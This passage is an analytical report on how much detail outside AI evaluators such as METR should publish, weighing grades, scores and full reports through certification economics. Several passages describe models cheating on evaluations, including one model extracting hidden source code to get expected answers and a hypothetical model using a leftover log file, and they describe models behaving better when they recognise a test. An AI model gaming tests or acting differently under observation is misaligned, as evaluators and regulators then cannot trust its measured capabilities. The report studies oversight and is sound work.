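# How much detail third-party AI evaluators should publish about frontier model risks

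## What an evaluation result contains and who reads it

In third-party AI evaluation, an organization outside the developer tests an AI model or reviews the developer's claims about it. This report concerns frontier models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems that perform within about a year of the state of the art. Governments, customers and the public want to know whether such a model could help someone make a weapon or attack a power grid, and whether it might act against the people who run it. The main reason for bringing in outsiders is that the developer, which knows most about these questions, also has a financial stake in the answers.

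After the tests, the outside evaluator must decide how much of its findings to publish. Economists study a similar choice made by certifiers, intermediaries that learn a product's quality and decide what to tell buyers.

### The evaluators and their tests

METR, a nonprofit, is one of the most active third-party evaluators. It lists evaluations going back to GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. It did most of them in partnership with the developer, but three, all of Chinese models, had no company involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, though it accepts free access and usage credits from developers, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Apollo Research, a safety lab, is another private evaluator. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies, and Brundage and colleagues report that their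 pre-release tests found safety problems that developers then fixed. The field is widening, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture alongside METR. By then, METR's team had begun to receive access close to that of an employee.

Some of this work involves no testing. Brundage and colleagues separate evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or company, from verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal version of that report and called the review relatively lightweight.

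Where evaluators do test a model, they ask one of two kinds of question. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model can do something that would enable serious harm. An early account of the methods, the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, describes four:

- automated question sets, which software marks against a rubric written by experts;
- agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools, for example breaking into a practice computer system to find a hidden "flag";
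- expert red teaming, in which specialists spend time probing the model by hand;
- human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

All four depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do. Evaluators may rewrite the prompts, train the model further, switch off its safeguards or improve the harness (the prompts, tools and control software the model works through). A low result after weak elicitation is poor evidence that the model lacks the capability.

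An alignment evaluation tests whether the model tends to act against the intentions of its developers or users. It might give the model a chance to conceal a mistake. A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would elsewhere, and this makes the results harder to interpret.

The raw material of an evaluation includes the tasks, the transcripts (step-by-step records of what the model wrote and did), the counts of successes and often a good deal of softer evidence. When METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model on tasks with checkable answers, it relied mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, together with Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. To review Anthropic's earlier report on sabotage risk, METR received internal documents and written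 answers, and interviewed key employees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research and development. According to a list that the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw training metrics, computing budgets, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. Much of the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the public version had several plausible readings, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to put it together. Interpreting such evidence therefore requires judgement well before anyone chooses a format for publication.

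### One result in three formats

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator gives a model 50 practice computer systems to break into, and the model succeeds on 41. The evaluator had decided before the test to treat any model scoring 80 percent or more as a serious help to attackers.

A grade is a result published as one of a few categories, such as pass or fail, a letter, or a risk level. Here the grade is "high". A busy reader can act on that at once, but cannot tell how close the result was to a different grade. Two fewer successes would have changed the grade to "moderate", while a model that solved all 50 tasks would also have been graded "high". A grade of "low" alone would have omitted a warning in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but added that those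 models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A score is a number on a finer scale than a grade, published with or without its uncertainty. The invented model scores 82 percent. If the 50 tasks are a fair sample of a larger pool of similar ones, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 69 to 90 percent, so the model could belong on either side of the threshold, which readers couldn't learn from the grade. A score also lets readers compare models and follow a trend, provided the test stays the same.

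Suppose the evaluator then reads the transcripts. In 4 of the 41 successes, the model never broke in, because it found the answer in a log file that the test's builders had left behind. Of the 9 failures, 3 came from crashes in the harness, and the other 6 were the longest tasks in the set, the ones most like an attack on a real company. If the evaluator counts the four shortcuts and the three crashes as failures, the model scores 37 out of 50, or 74 percent. If the evaluator discards all seven runs, the model scores 37 out of 43, or 86 percent. Both rules are defensible, but only the second puts the model above the threshold.

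A full report gives the methods, evidence, doubts and reasoning behind a result. In this case it would set out the shortcuts, the crashes and the six long failures, and explain the choice of counting rule and why the threshold is 80 percent. It would also describe the elicitation, how human experts did on the same tasks, any check for contamination (test questions or answers in the model's training data or search results), and any sign in the transcripts that the model knew it was being tested. Even a full report omits some things. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face had an appendix on methods, but not the prompts or the code.

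The invented numbers are tame beside a real case. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate then depended on what to do with the cheating:

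| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range where the tasks measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-run trend in capabilities. A reader who received only the standard figure of 11.3 hours would have had a number METR did not trust, without the evidence behind its conclusion.

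### The readers

People with quite different decisions to make read the same publication. For the invented test they might look like this:

| Reader | Decision | What bears on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether to release the model, and what to fix first | Transcripts of the shortcuts and the long failures |
| Regulator | Whether to demand stronger safeguards | Which side of the line the model falls on, and how firmly |
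| Legislator | Whether the law needs changing | The trend across models and companies |
| Business customer | Which model to buy, and for what work | Comparison with rival models |
| Rival developer | Whether to adopt the same tests and safeguards | Methods, in enough detail to repeat them |
| Outside scientist | Whether to accept the conclusion | The counting rule, the elicitation and the raw evidence |
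| Public | How worried to be, and whom to trust | The conclusion, and some reason to believe it |

Brundage and colleagues would add investors and insurers, who have to price the risk, to the list of readers. The list also includes rival developers, who Cotra argues find it socially and legally hard to share details in private, so public documents are the main way they learn about one another's work.

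Most people never read an evaluator's report. METR's assessment of Anthropic estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarized this as the company developing its systems "twice as quickly as last year". Someone who passes on a result is likely to shorten it, whatever format the evaluator chooses.

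Attackers also read published evaluations. A full report on the invented test might describe the prompts and tools that raised the model's success rate, which could help someone plan a break-in. Philosophers and security researchers call this an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. Brundage and colleagues observe that criminals and states already misuse AI systems, and that developers already withhold details of how they think an attacker might use a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

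### Blackwell's result

Evaluation results have many readers, but it helps to start with one. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied when one source of information is better than another for every decision a person might face. An "experiment" is anything that yields evidence about an unknown state of the world, so an evaluation result counts as one. One experiment is more informative than a second if a decision-maker using the first can achieve any expected loss achievable with the second, whatever the decision and the stakes. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever someone could produce the second result from the first without looking at the world again, by applying a rule or adding random noise.

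Anyone with the full report can work out the 82 percent, and anyone with the 82 percent and the evaluator's line can work out the grade. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2022) note in *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems* that no rational decision-maker would prefer to observe the less informative experiment. A person with the score can always act only on the grade it implies, so having the score cannot leave them worse off.

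Suppose a regulator must decide whether to require extra safeguards on models graded "high". Half of these models score about 82 percent and half score close to 100. Safeguards impose a loss of 4 units per model. Without them, the expected loss is 2 units for a model at 82 percent and 10 units for a model near 100. If the regulator sees only the grade, it should require safeguards for every model, because the average loss is 4 units with them and 6 without. With the score, the regulator can waive them for models at 82 percent, which lowers the average loss to 3. If the expected loss without safeguards were 5 units at 82 percent instead of 2, the regulator would require them for every model anyway, so the score would make no difference.

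QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that one signal serves every decision-maker at least as well as another if and only if the other can be generated from it. Some pairs of publications therefore cannot be ranked. For example, neither a bare score nor a grade with a page of reasons can be generated from the other, so which is better depends on the decision.

There is a larger limit. The theorem concerns a single rational person, who reads the evidence correctly and at no cost, and whose reading changes nothing else. Publication to the whole world does not meet those conditions. But the theorem does put a burden on anyone who argues for withholding detail, who must name something else that changes when the detail comes out. There are four main candidates:

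- Who agrees to be tested. A developer that expects an embarrassing report may refuse access, and then nobody learns anything.
- How developers behave. A company that knows the exact tasks can train its model to pass them.
- Who else reads. Detail that helps a regulator may help an attacker or a competitor as well.
- How people misread the result. Someone may take "82 percent" for the chance of a successful attack on a real company.

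Each of these is an empirical claim, and the effect it describes has to be large enough to outweigh what honest readers lose. Some can also support publishing more detail. For example, a developer that expects outsiders to read about its shortcuts may work harder to prevent them.

### Four positions

Positions on how much to publish differ largely over which of these changes matter most. The first is that evaluators should publish only a grade and keep the evidence private. The second is that they should publish scores, with their uncertainty, on a scale that allows comparison between models and companies. The third, which Cotra defends, is that they should publish as much of the evidence for their conclusions as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views. The fourth is layered disclosure, which gives the public, trusted bodies and the developer different amounts of detail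 about the same evaluation. Brundage and colleagues propose a version in which outsiders get a summary or a redacted report, while company boards, executives and in some cases regulators see the whole text.

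## The case for publishing only a grade

Many certifiers measure quality precisely but publish much cruder results. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, typically keeps exact results confidential and tells the public only that a product passed. The US government's Energy Star label marks an appliance as efficient without giving its energy use. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) call this a puzzle in *Coarse Grades*, because a certifier that already has the exact figure saves nothing by hiding it.

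Economists have several explanations for why certifiers publish coarse grades instead of exact results. In some, the certifier or its clients gain while the public loses, which gives an AI evaluator no good reason to do the same. Another is that the public may learn more from coarse grades than from exact results if grades persuade more companies to accept a test. This is probably the best argument for publishing only grades in AI, though it relies on assumptions about developers that are only partly true.

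### When silence looks bad

The economics of disclosure starts from unravelling, a result that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews it and later work. Imagine a market where quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each seller knows the quality of its own good and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If nobody discloses, every good sells for 0.5, so sellers whose goods are worth more than 0.5 will disclose. Buyers then know that the remaining goods lie between 0 and 0.5 and pay only 0.25 for them, which gives sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 a reason to disclose too. This continues until only the seller with the worst good has nothing to gain by disclosing.

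If AI developers were in this position, there would be little need to debate how much detail to publish, because each would publish its exact evaluation results and readers would assume the worst about any company that didn't.

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result, many of them strong. Proving quality usually costs money, so only sellers above a certain quality find it worthwhile. Customers have to notice when a seller discloses nothing and draw the right conclusion, which they often fail to do. American restaurants, for example, have not usually disclosed their hygiene reports until regulators compelled them. Quality also has to lie on a single scale, but an AI model might be of little use to someone making a weapon and still be prone to deceiving its users. Finally, a seller may worry that disclosure will put people off the whole product category, which is how Dranove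 and Jin explain why even the makers of less harmful cigarettes were reluctant to publish figures on long-term harm.

Unravelling also fails if outsiders can't tell whether a seller has any evidence to disclose. Dye showed in 1985 that sellers with bad results can then keep quiet and pass for sellers who never ran a test. This seems a realistic worry about AI, because when a developer publishes nothing on whether its model helps with cyberattacks, readers can't tell whether the company found something alarming or never tested for it.

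### How a certifier can profit from vagueness

An outside certifier could fill these gaps, but it has its own interests. In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studied a certifier that learns what sellers know and then chooses what to reveal to buyers. To illustrate the argument with the evenly spread market, suppose that testing costs the certifier nothing and that it charges every applicant the same fee.

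Under full disclosure, a seller of quality q who buys a certificate for a fee P sells at q and keeps q − P. Sellers below some quality x don't buy one, and buyers pay them the average quality of that group, x/2. A seller at x does equally well with or without a certificate, so x − P = x/2, which means x = 2P. A share 1 − 2P of all sellers therefore pays the fee, and the certifier earns P(1 − 2P). This is highest at a fee of 1/4, where the top half of sellers buy certificates and the certifier earns 1/8.

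Suppose the certifier publishes only whether a good is above some line p. Goods that pass have an average quality of (1 + p)/2, and the rest have an average of p/2. The difference is 1/2 wherever the line is set, so the certifier can charge 1/2 and every seller above the line will be just barely willing to pay. Its income is (1 − p)/2, which rises as the line is lowered. It earns 1/4 with the line at 0.5 and 0.495 with the line at 0.01. In the limit, everyone passes, the certifier earns 1/2, and buyers learn from the certificate only that the seller applied for it. Sellers pay anyway, because buyers would assume that a good without a certificate is the worst on the market.

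In this extreme case, buyers know no more than they would without the certifier. Sellers are much worse off, because each would otherwise have sold its good for 1/2 and kept the money. Lizzeri proved for a class of markets that a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and that it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

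Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the example, a rival could offer exact results for a fee of 0.2. A seller of quality 0.9 would switch, because it would keep 0.7 instead of nothing. As the best sellers leave, the vague certificate loses value for those who remain, and unravelling starts again. But competition does not always help. Dranove and Jin cite later work in which it makes matters worse, because sellers shop around for the most favourable verdict.

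*The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that the vagueness also depends on the flat fee. A certifier that could charge each seller according to its result would not need to hide anything. In the example, it could disclose every result exactly, charge a seller of quality q a fee of q, and still earn 1/2 on average. With a flat fee, it has to report results vaguely so that weak sellers find the certificate worth buying.

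*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. It also finds that a planner acting for society could do better by raising the standard.

This may explain why coarse grades are so common, but it doesn't justify them. In the example, the monopolist's pass is worthless to the buyer who reads it. Many respected certifiers publish only a pass, but some of them may have chosen the format that earns them the most, so their practice is weak evidence that AI evaluators should do the same.

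### How a coarse grade can inform the public

Harbaugh and Rasmusen drop the assumption that the certifier seeks profit. Their certifier aims only to make the public's estimates of quality as accurate as possible. It measures accuracy by the mean squared error, which is the squared gap between a good's true quality and the public's estimate, averaged over all goods. In the evenly spread market with no certifier, buyers guess 0.5 for everything, and the error is 1/12, or about 0.083.

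A seller that applies pays no fee but bears a fixed cost c in "time and trouble". Suppose c is 0.4 and the certifier publishes exact results. A seller of quality 0.7 would net 0.3 by applying. Sellers who stay out get 0.4, because buyers know untested goods lie between 0 and 0.8. So this seller stays out, along with everyone else below 0.8. The public learns the exact quality of the top fifth of the market and very little about the rest, and the error is (2/3)c³, or about 0.043.

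With a pass/fail grade and a passing line of 0.5, goods that pass sell for 0.75 and the others for 0.25. The difference of 0.5 is more than the cost of applying, so every seller in the top half of the market applies, including the seller at 0.7. Buyers can no longer tell an excellent good from a decent one, but they know much more about the middle of the market. The error is 1/48 (about 0.021), roughly half the error under exact grading.

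The comparison reverses when the cost of applying is low. At a cost of 0.1, everyone above 0.2 applies under exact grading, which leaves an error of about 0.0007. The error from this pass/fail scheme is still 0.021, around thirty times as large. The two schemes have equal error at a cost of about 0.31.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen also consider a mixed scheme they call honours grading, in which the certifier gives middling applicants a plain pass and publishes exact results for the best. In the evenly spread market, they set the passing line at c and begin exact reporting at 2c.

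| Scheme | Share tested at cost 0.4 | Error at cost 0.4 | Share tested at cost 0.1 | Error at cost 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact results | 20% | 0.043 | 80% | 0.0007 |
| Pass/fail at 0.5 | 50% | 0.021 | 50% | 0.021 |
| Honours | 60% | 0.011 | 90% | 0.0002 |

They prove that publishing exact results for every applicant is never the most informative policy, and that the best policy is always either pass/fail or honours. But they also prove that as the cost of applying approaches zero, the best policy is an honours scheme in which the certifier publishes almost every applicant's exact result. So the theory supports publishing only a grade when cooperation is expensive for the company. Otherwise it supports publishing a good deal of detail, with a vague "pass" for results near the bottom.

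In some markets, sellers will accept a coarse grade or no certification at all. If the number of goods rises in proportion to quality, so that high quality is common, no seller will pay for exact grading once it costs more than 1/3, but pass/fail grading can still attract sellers at costs up to 2/3. Buyers already think well of untested goods in such a market, so a good seller gains little from proving its exact quality. An evaluator who insisted on publishing full detail could therefore have nothing to evaluate.

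Several grades may work better than a single pass mark when the public already trusts some companies more than others. A bare pass may be worth the trouble to a company with a poor reputation, but a company with a good reputation needs a higher grade to aim for. Harbaugh and Rasmusen show that a certifier who must use one scheme for both kinds of company can sometimes do best with multiple coarse grades. Their real-world example is the LEED scheme for green buildings, which runs from "Certified" to "Platinum".

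The evidence from environmental labels fits the theory. Among 174 voluntary labels in rich countries, Harbaugh and Rasmusen found only 5 with exact grades or more than a few levels, while all 5 mandatory labels they found gave fine or exact grades. Energy Star is voluntary and coarse, but the EnergyGuide label is mandatory on large appliances and gives the energy use and expected cost. Five mandatory labels is a small sample, though, and Harbaugh and Rasmusen acknowledged in a 2014 draft that the pattern might also arise because governments are more likely to mandate labels where quality is easy to measure.

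### Uncertain sellers, rejection and bribes

Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume that sellers know their own quality before they apply. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, consider sellers who must buy a test to learn theirs. A seller can hide its result, and buyers can't tell whether it took the test. If the test is very precise, a profit-seeking certifier sets a high fee that only some sellers pay, and sellers with bad results can hide among those who never bought the test. A regulator who makes the test less precise can lower the fee enough that every seller buys the test. Buyers then have reason to suspect any seller that shows no result, so unravelling resumes and the market ends up with more information than under the precise test.

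In one version of Asseyer and Weksler's result, the regulator groups all outcomes below a cutoff and reveals those above it exactly. This resembles honours grading, although they reach it by a different route. They note that credit ratings have around 20 steps and only about half of US municipal bonds are rated, while Energy Star has three possible outcomes and covers 96 percent of the US dishwasher market. Bonds and dishwashers differ in many other ways, so this is more an illustration than a test. They also caution that the amount of information on a market is not the same as social welfare.

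The risk of failing gives uncertain sellers another reason to dislike detail. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) models certifiers that compete for these sellers' business. A public rejection would hurt a seller's later attempts to get a certificate elsewhere, so certifiers that want customers keep rejections secret. Scientific journals also keep rejections secret, so an author can submit a rejected paper to a less prestigious journal without readers knowing. A seller also prefers a simple acceptance to a finer grade if it mainly wants buyers to adopt its product, it can't charge them more for higher quality, and they are already inclined to adopt it. A finer grade would then bring little reward for a very good result but could lead buyers to reject the product after a poor one.

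An AI developer that mainly wants a go-ahead to release its model gains little from passing by a wide margin, and it may lose a lot if the public hears that it barely passed. This supports publishing only a grade, since a pass/fail result would make testing less frightening for the developer. But the same fear would lead the developer to prefer an evaluator who also conceals failures, and the public has no reason to want that.

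Vague certificates can also protect a certifier from corruption, according to *Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013). Suppose half of all products are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. If certificates are exact, the maker of a worthless product would pay up to 1 for a false certificate. Now suppose the certifier gives its top certificate to a random half of the products worth 1, and an ordinary certificate to everything else. One in three products with the ordinary certificate is worth 1, so that certificate is worth 1/3, and a maker would pay at most 2/3 to exchange it for the top one. The smaller bribe makes it easier for the certifier to stay honest. Pollrich and Wagner find that this matters when the certifier puts only a moderate value on its future income. A certifier that cares a lot about the future can resist bribes even under full disclosure.

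It isn't clear that this helps the case for pass/fail grades, because the certifier in this model adds noise instead of setting a pass/fail line. In the evenly spread market, with the line at 0.5, a false pass is worth 0.5 to any seller who falls short. That is less than a seller at 0.1 could gain from a forged score of 1, but far more than the 0.02 a seller at 0.49 would gain from raising an exact score to 0.51. A pass/fail line therefore makes big lies less tempting but increases the temptation to tell small ones, which are presumably harder to catch. Even without bribery, the same incentive encourages companies to aim for results just over the line.

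### Grades in frontier AI

The best-known letter grades in AI safety are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes twice a year. The index grades companies' safety practices rather than individual models. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts used 37 indicators to grade nine companies from A to F in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. The institute says it wants a format that both specialists and general audiences can follow, and a way to compare companies that otherwise vouch for themselves.

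Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anyone can understand that in a few seconds. The index also gives the average score behind each grade, which reveals differences that the letters hide. A C covers scores from 2.0 up to 2.3, and OpenAI scored 2.28 while Google DeepMind scored 2.01. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition and missed keeping it by 0.02. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether 0.02 is small compared with the disagreement among the seven reviewers. An overall grade also hides differences between categories. Anthropic's C+ combined a B+ for information sharing with a D+ for existential safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling highly advanced AI.

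The index is a poor example of a grade-only policy, because the institute publishes the evidence on each company alongside its letter grades. It can do so partly because it doesn't need the companies' permission. It works from public material and a voluntary survey, and it still graded the four companies that did not respond to the survey. Taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so the institute in effect lowers the grades of companies that don't respond, instead of leaving readers to mark them down. This fits Harbaugh and Rasmusen's prediction that a certifier who needs no cooperation will publish fine detail.

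Developers use grades of another kind in their own safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, has two main levels of dangerous capability. A model counts as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and as "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's reason for having levels is that each comes with specific commitments. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. (These levels describe the model, unlike the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, which describe how thorough an audit was.)

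A grade works well when everyone accepts where the line is and what should happen when a model crosses it, because someone who only has to carry out the rule then needs to know only which side the model is on. An outside evaluator could check the developer's classification and publish "High" or "not High", leaving out detail that might interest an attacker or a competitor. A company would also find it hard to play down a definite verdict as one ambiguous result among many.

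In practice the rules are often too loose for that, and the looser they are, the more explanation a grade needs. The Future of Life Institute criticizes companies' frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. It urges OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and to end its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It found no procedure at xAI that connects a breached threshold to a release decision. If "High" has no measurable definition, two evaluators could reach different verdicts from the same evidence, and readers who saw only the verdicts couldn't tell why. And if executives can override the result, the public can't tell from the grade what will happen next.

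### Which assumptions carry over

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so Lizzeri's reason for coarse grades doesn't apply to it directly. Asseyer and Weksler's reason doesn't either, at least in its original form, because an imprecise test in their model works by lowering the fee. But evaluators also want access, which developers control. An evaluator given a few days of ordinary use learns much less than one given internal documents and interviews.

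Farhi and colleagues' argument still applies when an evaluator charges no fee because, they note, their results also hold for certifiers that maximize market share instead of profit. An evaluator that wants to test as many frontier models as possible resembles such a certifier, even if its motives are admirable. It has some reason to keep a developer's failures quiet so that the developer, or its rivals, will come back. Choosing a grade-only format to secure access may therefore be sensible, but an evaluator that had grown too accommodating would make the same choice, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

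Evaluators also depend on developers for some of their evidence. Corrao studies certifiers who rely on what the certified party reports, as environmental auditors of factories in India often do. The best disclosure policies in that setting are much more detailed than Lizzeri's pass/fail rule, and they let the certified party keep some of the gains. This result is more relevant to METR's reviews of company risk reports than to tests that evaluators run themselves.

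Harbaugh and Rasmusen's argument depends on how much of a burden cooperation is for a developer, compared with what it gains from a good result. The burden includes staff time, security checks and the risk that secrets leak. Nobody seems to have measured whether it is closer to 0.4 or 0.1 on their scale. Some evidence suggests that the leading companies can bear it. METR has published unflattering findings about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic gave METR closer access after reviews that contained criticism. But this sample is biased because it excludes developers who refused to cooperate over the level of detail.

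The harm from disclosure probably also grows with the amount of detail, because competitors can learn more from a full report than from a grade, whereas in the model it is the same for every scheme. That strengthens the case for publishing less, but not necessarily for publishing only a grade, since an evaluator could remove the sensitive passages and publish the rest.

The participation argument doesn't apply when an evaluator needs no cooperation from the developer, as in METR's tests of three Chinese models. Once a model is on public sale or its weights are free to download, the developer can't easily prevent a test by refusing to help. The same would be true if a law required developers to accept testing before release. The argument is strongest for unreleased models and for evidence that only the company holds, such as training records and staff interviews. These cases may well matter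 most for catastrophic risk, but they are only part of what evaluators do.

The theory also assumes perfect measurement, which nobody has in AI. In the invented test of practice break-ins, the choice of counting rule alone moved the model across the line, so a developer can't be sure in advance of passing such a test. In the pass/fail example, a pass is worth 0.5 and applying costs 0.4. If prices stay the same and a failure looks no different from not applying, a seller needs at least an 80 percent chance of passing to make applying worthwhile, so uncertainty could deter some of the middling applicants that the coarse grade was supposed to attract.

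The market may not reward a good safety grade, either. In all these models, higher quality means a higher price, but customers for AI mostly pay for capability, and dangerous capabilities tend to come with useful ones. A "High" rating for cyber capability might worry a regulator but impress a software company. If a good safety result brings a developer very little, a coarser format won't persuade it to apply. In the evenly spread market, nobody applies under any of the three schemes once the cost exceeds 0.5. Regulators, insurers or large customers could create enough of a reward by insisting on a grade, but then the pressure to take part would come from them, and they could perhaps insist on more than a grade.

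Harbaugh and Rasmusen also treat quality as fixed, whereas a developer can make its model safer. In *Strategic certification and provision of quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) let sellers choose their quality and find that a certifier improves it, but not to the level full information would produce. A developer whose model passes comfortably has little reason to spend more on safety if nobody outside will see the difference.

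Finally, the public has to notice which developers have no grade. The pass/fail scheme in the example informs people about the bottom half of the market as well as the top because they can infer that a good without a certificate is worth about 0.25. Frontier developers are few, so they should be easier to keep track of than dishwashers, but most readers don't know which companies an evaluator approached, which refused, or which took a test and had the result kept private. An evaluator that publishes only grades would need to publish that list too, including the failures. Some developers would refuse on those terms, so the evaluator would lose some of the participation that the grades were meant to secure.

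## The case for publishing comparable scores

A score takes up hardly more space than a grade, but it lets readers set their own thresholds. The evaluator in the invented test of practice break-ins set its threshold at 80 percent. The operator of a power grid might want extra protection against any model that scores above 40 percent, while a small software firm might not worry until 90. Both can compare a score of 82 percent with their own thresholds, whereas a grade of "high" is of little use to them.

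Scores can also give earlier warning than grades. If four successive models score 35, 52, 70 and 82 percent on the same test, a legislator who sees only grades reads "moderate" three times and then "high". With scores, the legislator could see the rise by the second or third model.

A score also reveals much less than a transcript. An attacker who reads "82 percent" learns that the model is worth trying, but not which prompts or tools produced that result. A rival developer learns little about how the model was trained. A developer that would never let an evaluator publish transcripts might therefore let it publish a score.

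METR's time horizon is the best-known score in AI evaluation. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip writes that a policymaker with time to follow only one indicator should arguably follow METR's chart of it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development. Few of the people it persuaded would have read hundreds of transcripts. Many readers also conclude more from the chart than it shows. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that some enthusiasts treat it as proof that machines will soon match skilled humans at most work, although the tasks behind it cover only programming and AI research.

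### How METR measures a time horizon

METR usually reports a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model itself usually works much faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The easiest included picking out a certain type of file from a list of four, which takes a person about 3 seconds. A hard one, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about 8 hours.

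For most tasks, METR paid professionals to make the attempt and took the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes of 1 hour and 4 hours would give 2 hours. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and software marked the attempts. Finally, METR fitted this curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the successes and failures.

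For example, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours and a β of 0.86 (using natural logarithms) should succeed 80 percent of the time on 24-minute tasks and 20 percent of the time on 10-hour ones. This steepness is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones. The 80 percent horizon is more useful to someone who needs reliable work.

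These scores are averages over tasks that vary a lot. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. They trusted this trend more than the figure for any one model. If METR's tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long by a similar factor, which leaves the doubling time unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, supports this. Allowing for errors in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but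 a systematic error in those times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does. If so, a higher score is still some evidence of a better model, but readers should be careful about saying how much better.

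### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly all the tasks, and the few long ones left could hardly distinguish it from a much stronger model. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

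Adding harder tasks can make new scores incomparable with old ones. After expanding its tasks and changing its testing software in January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. Some of the others were no longer available, and some would have needed a substantially different harness. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals.

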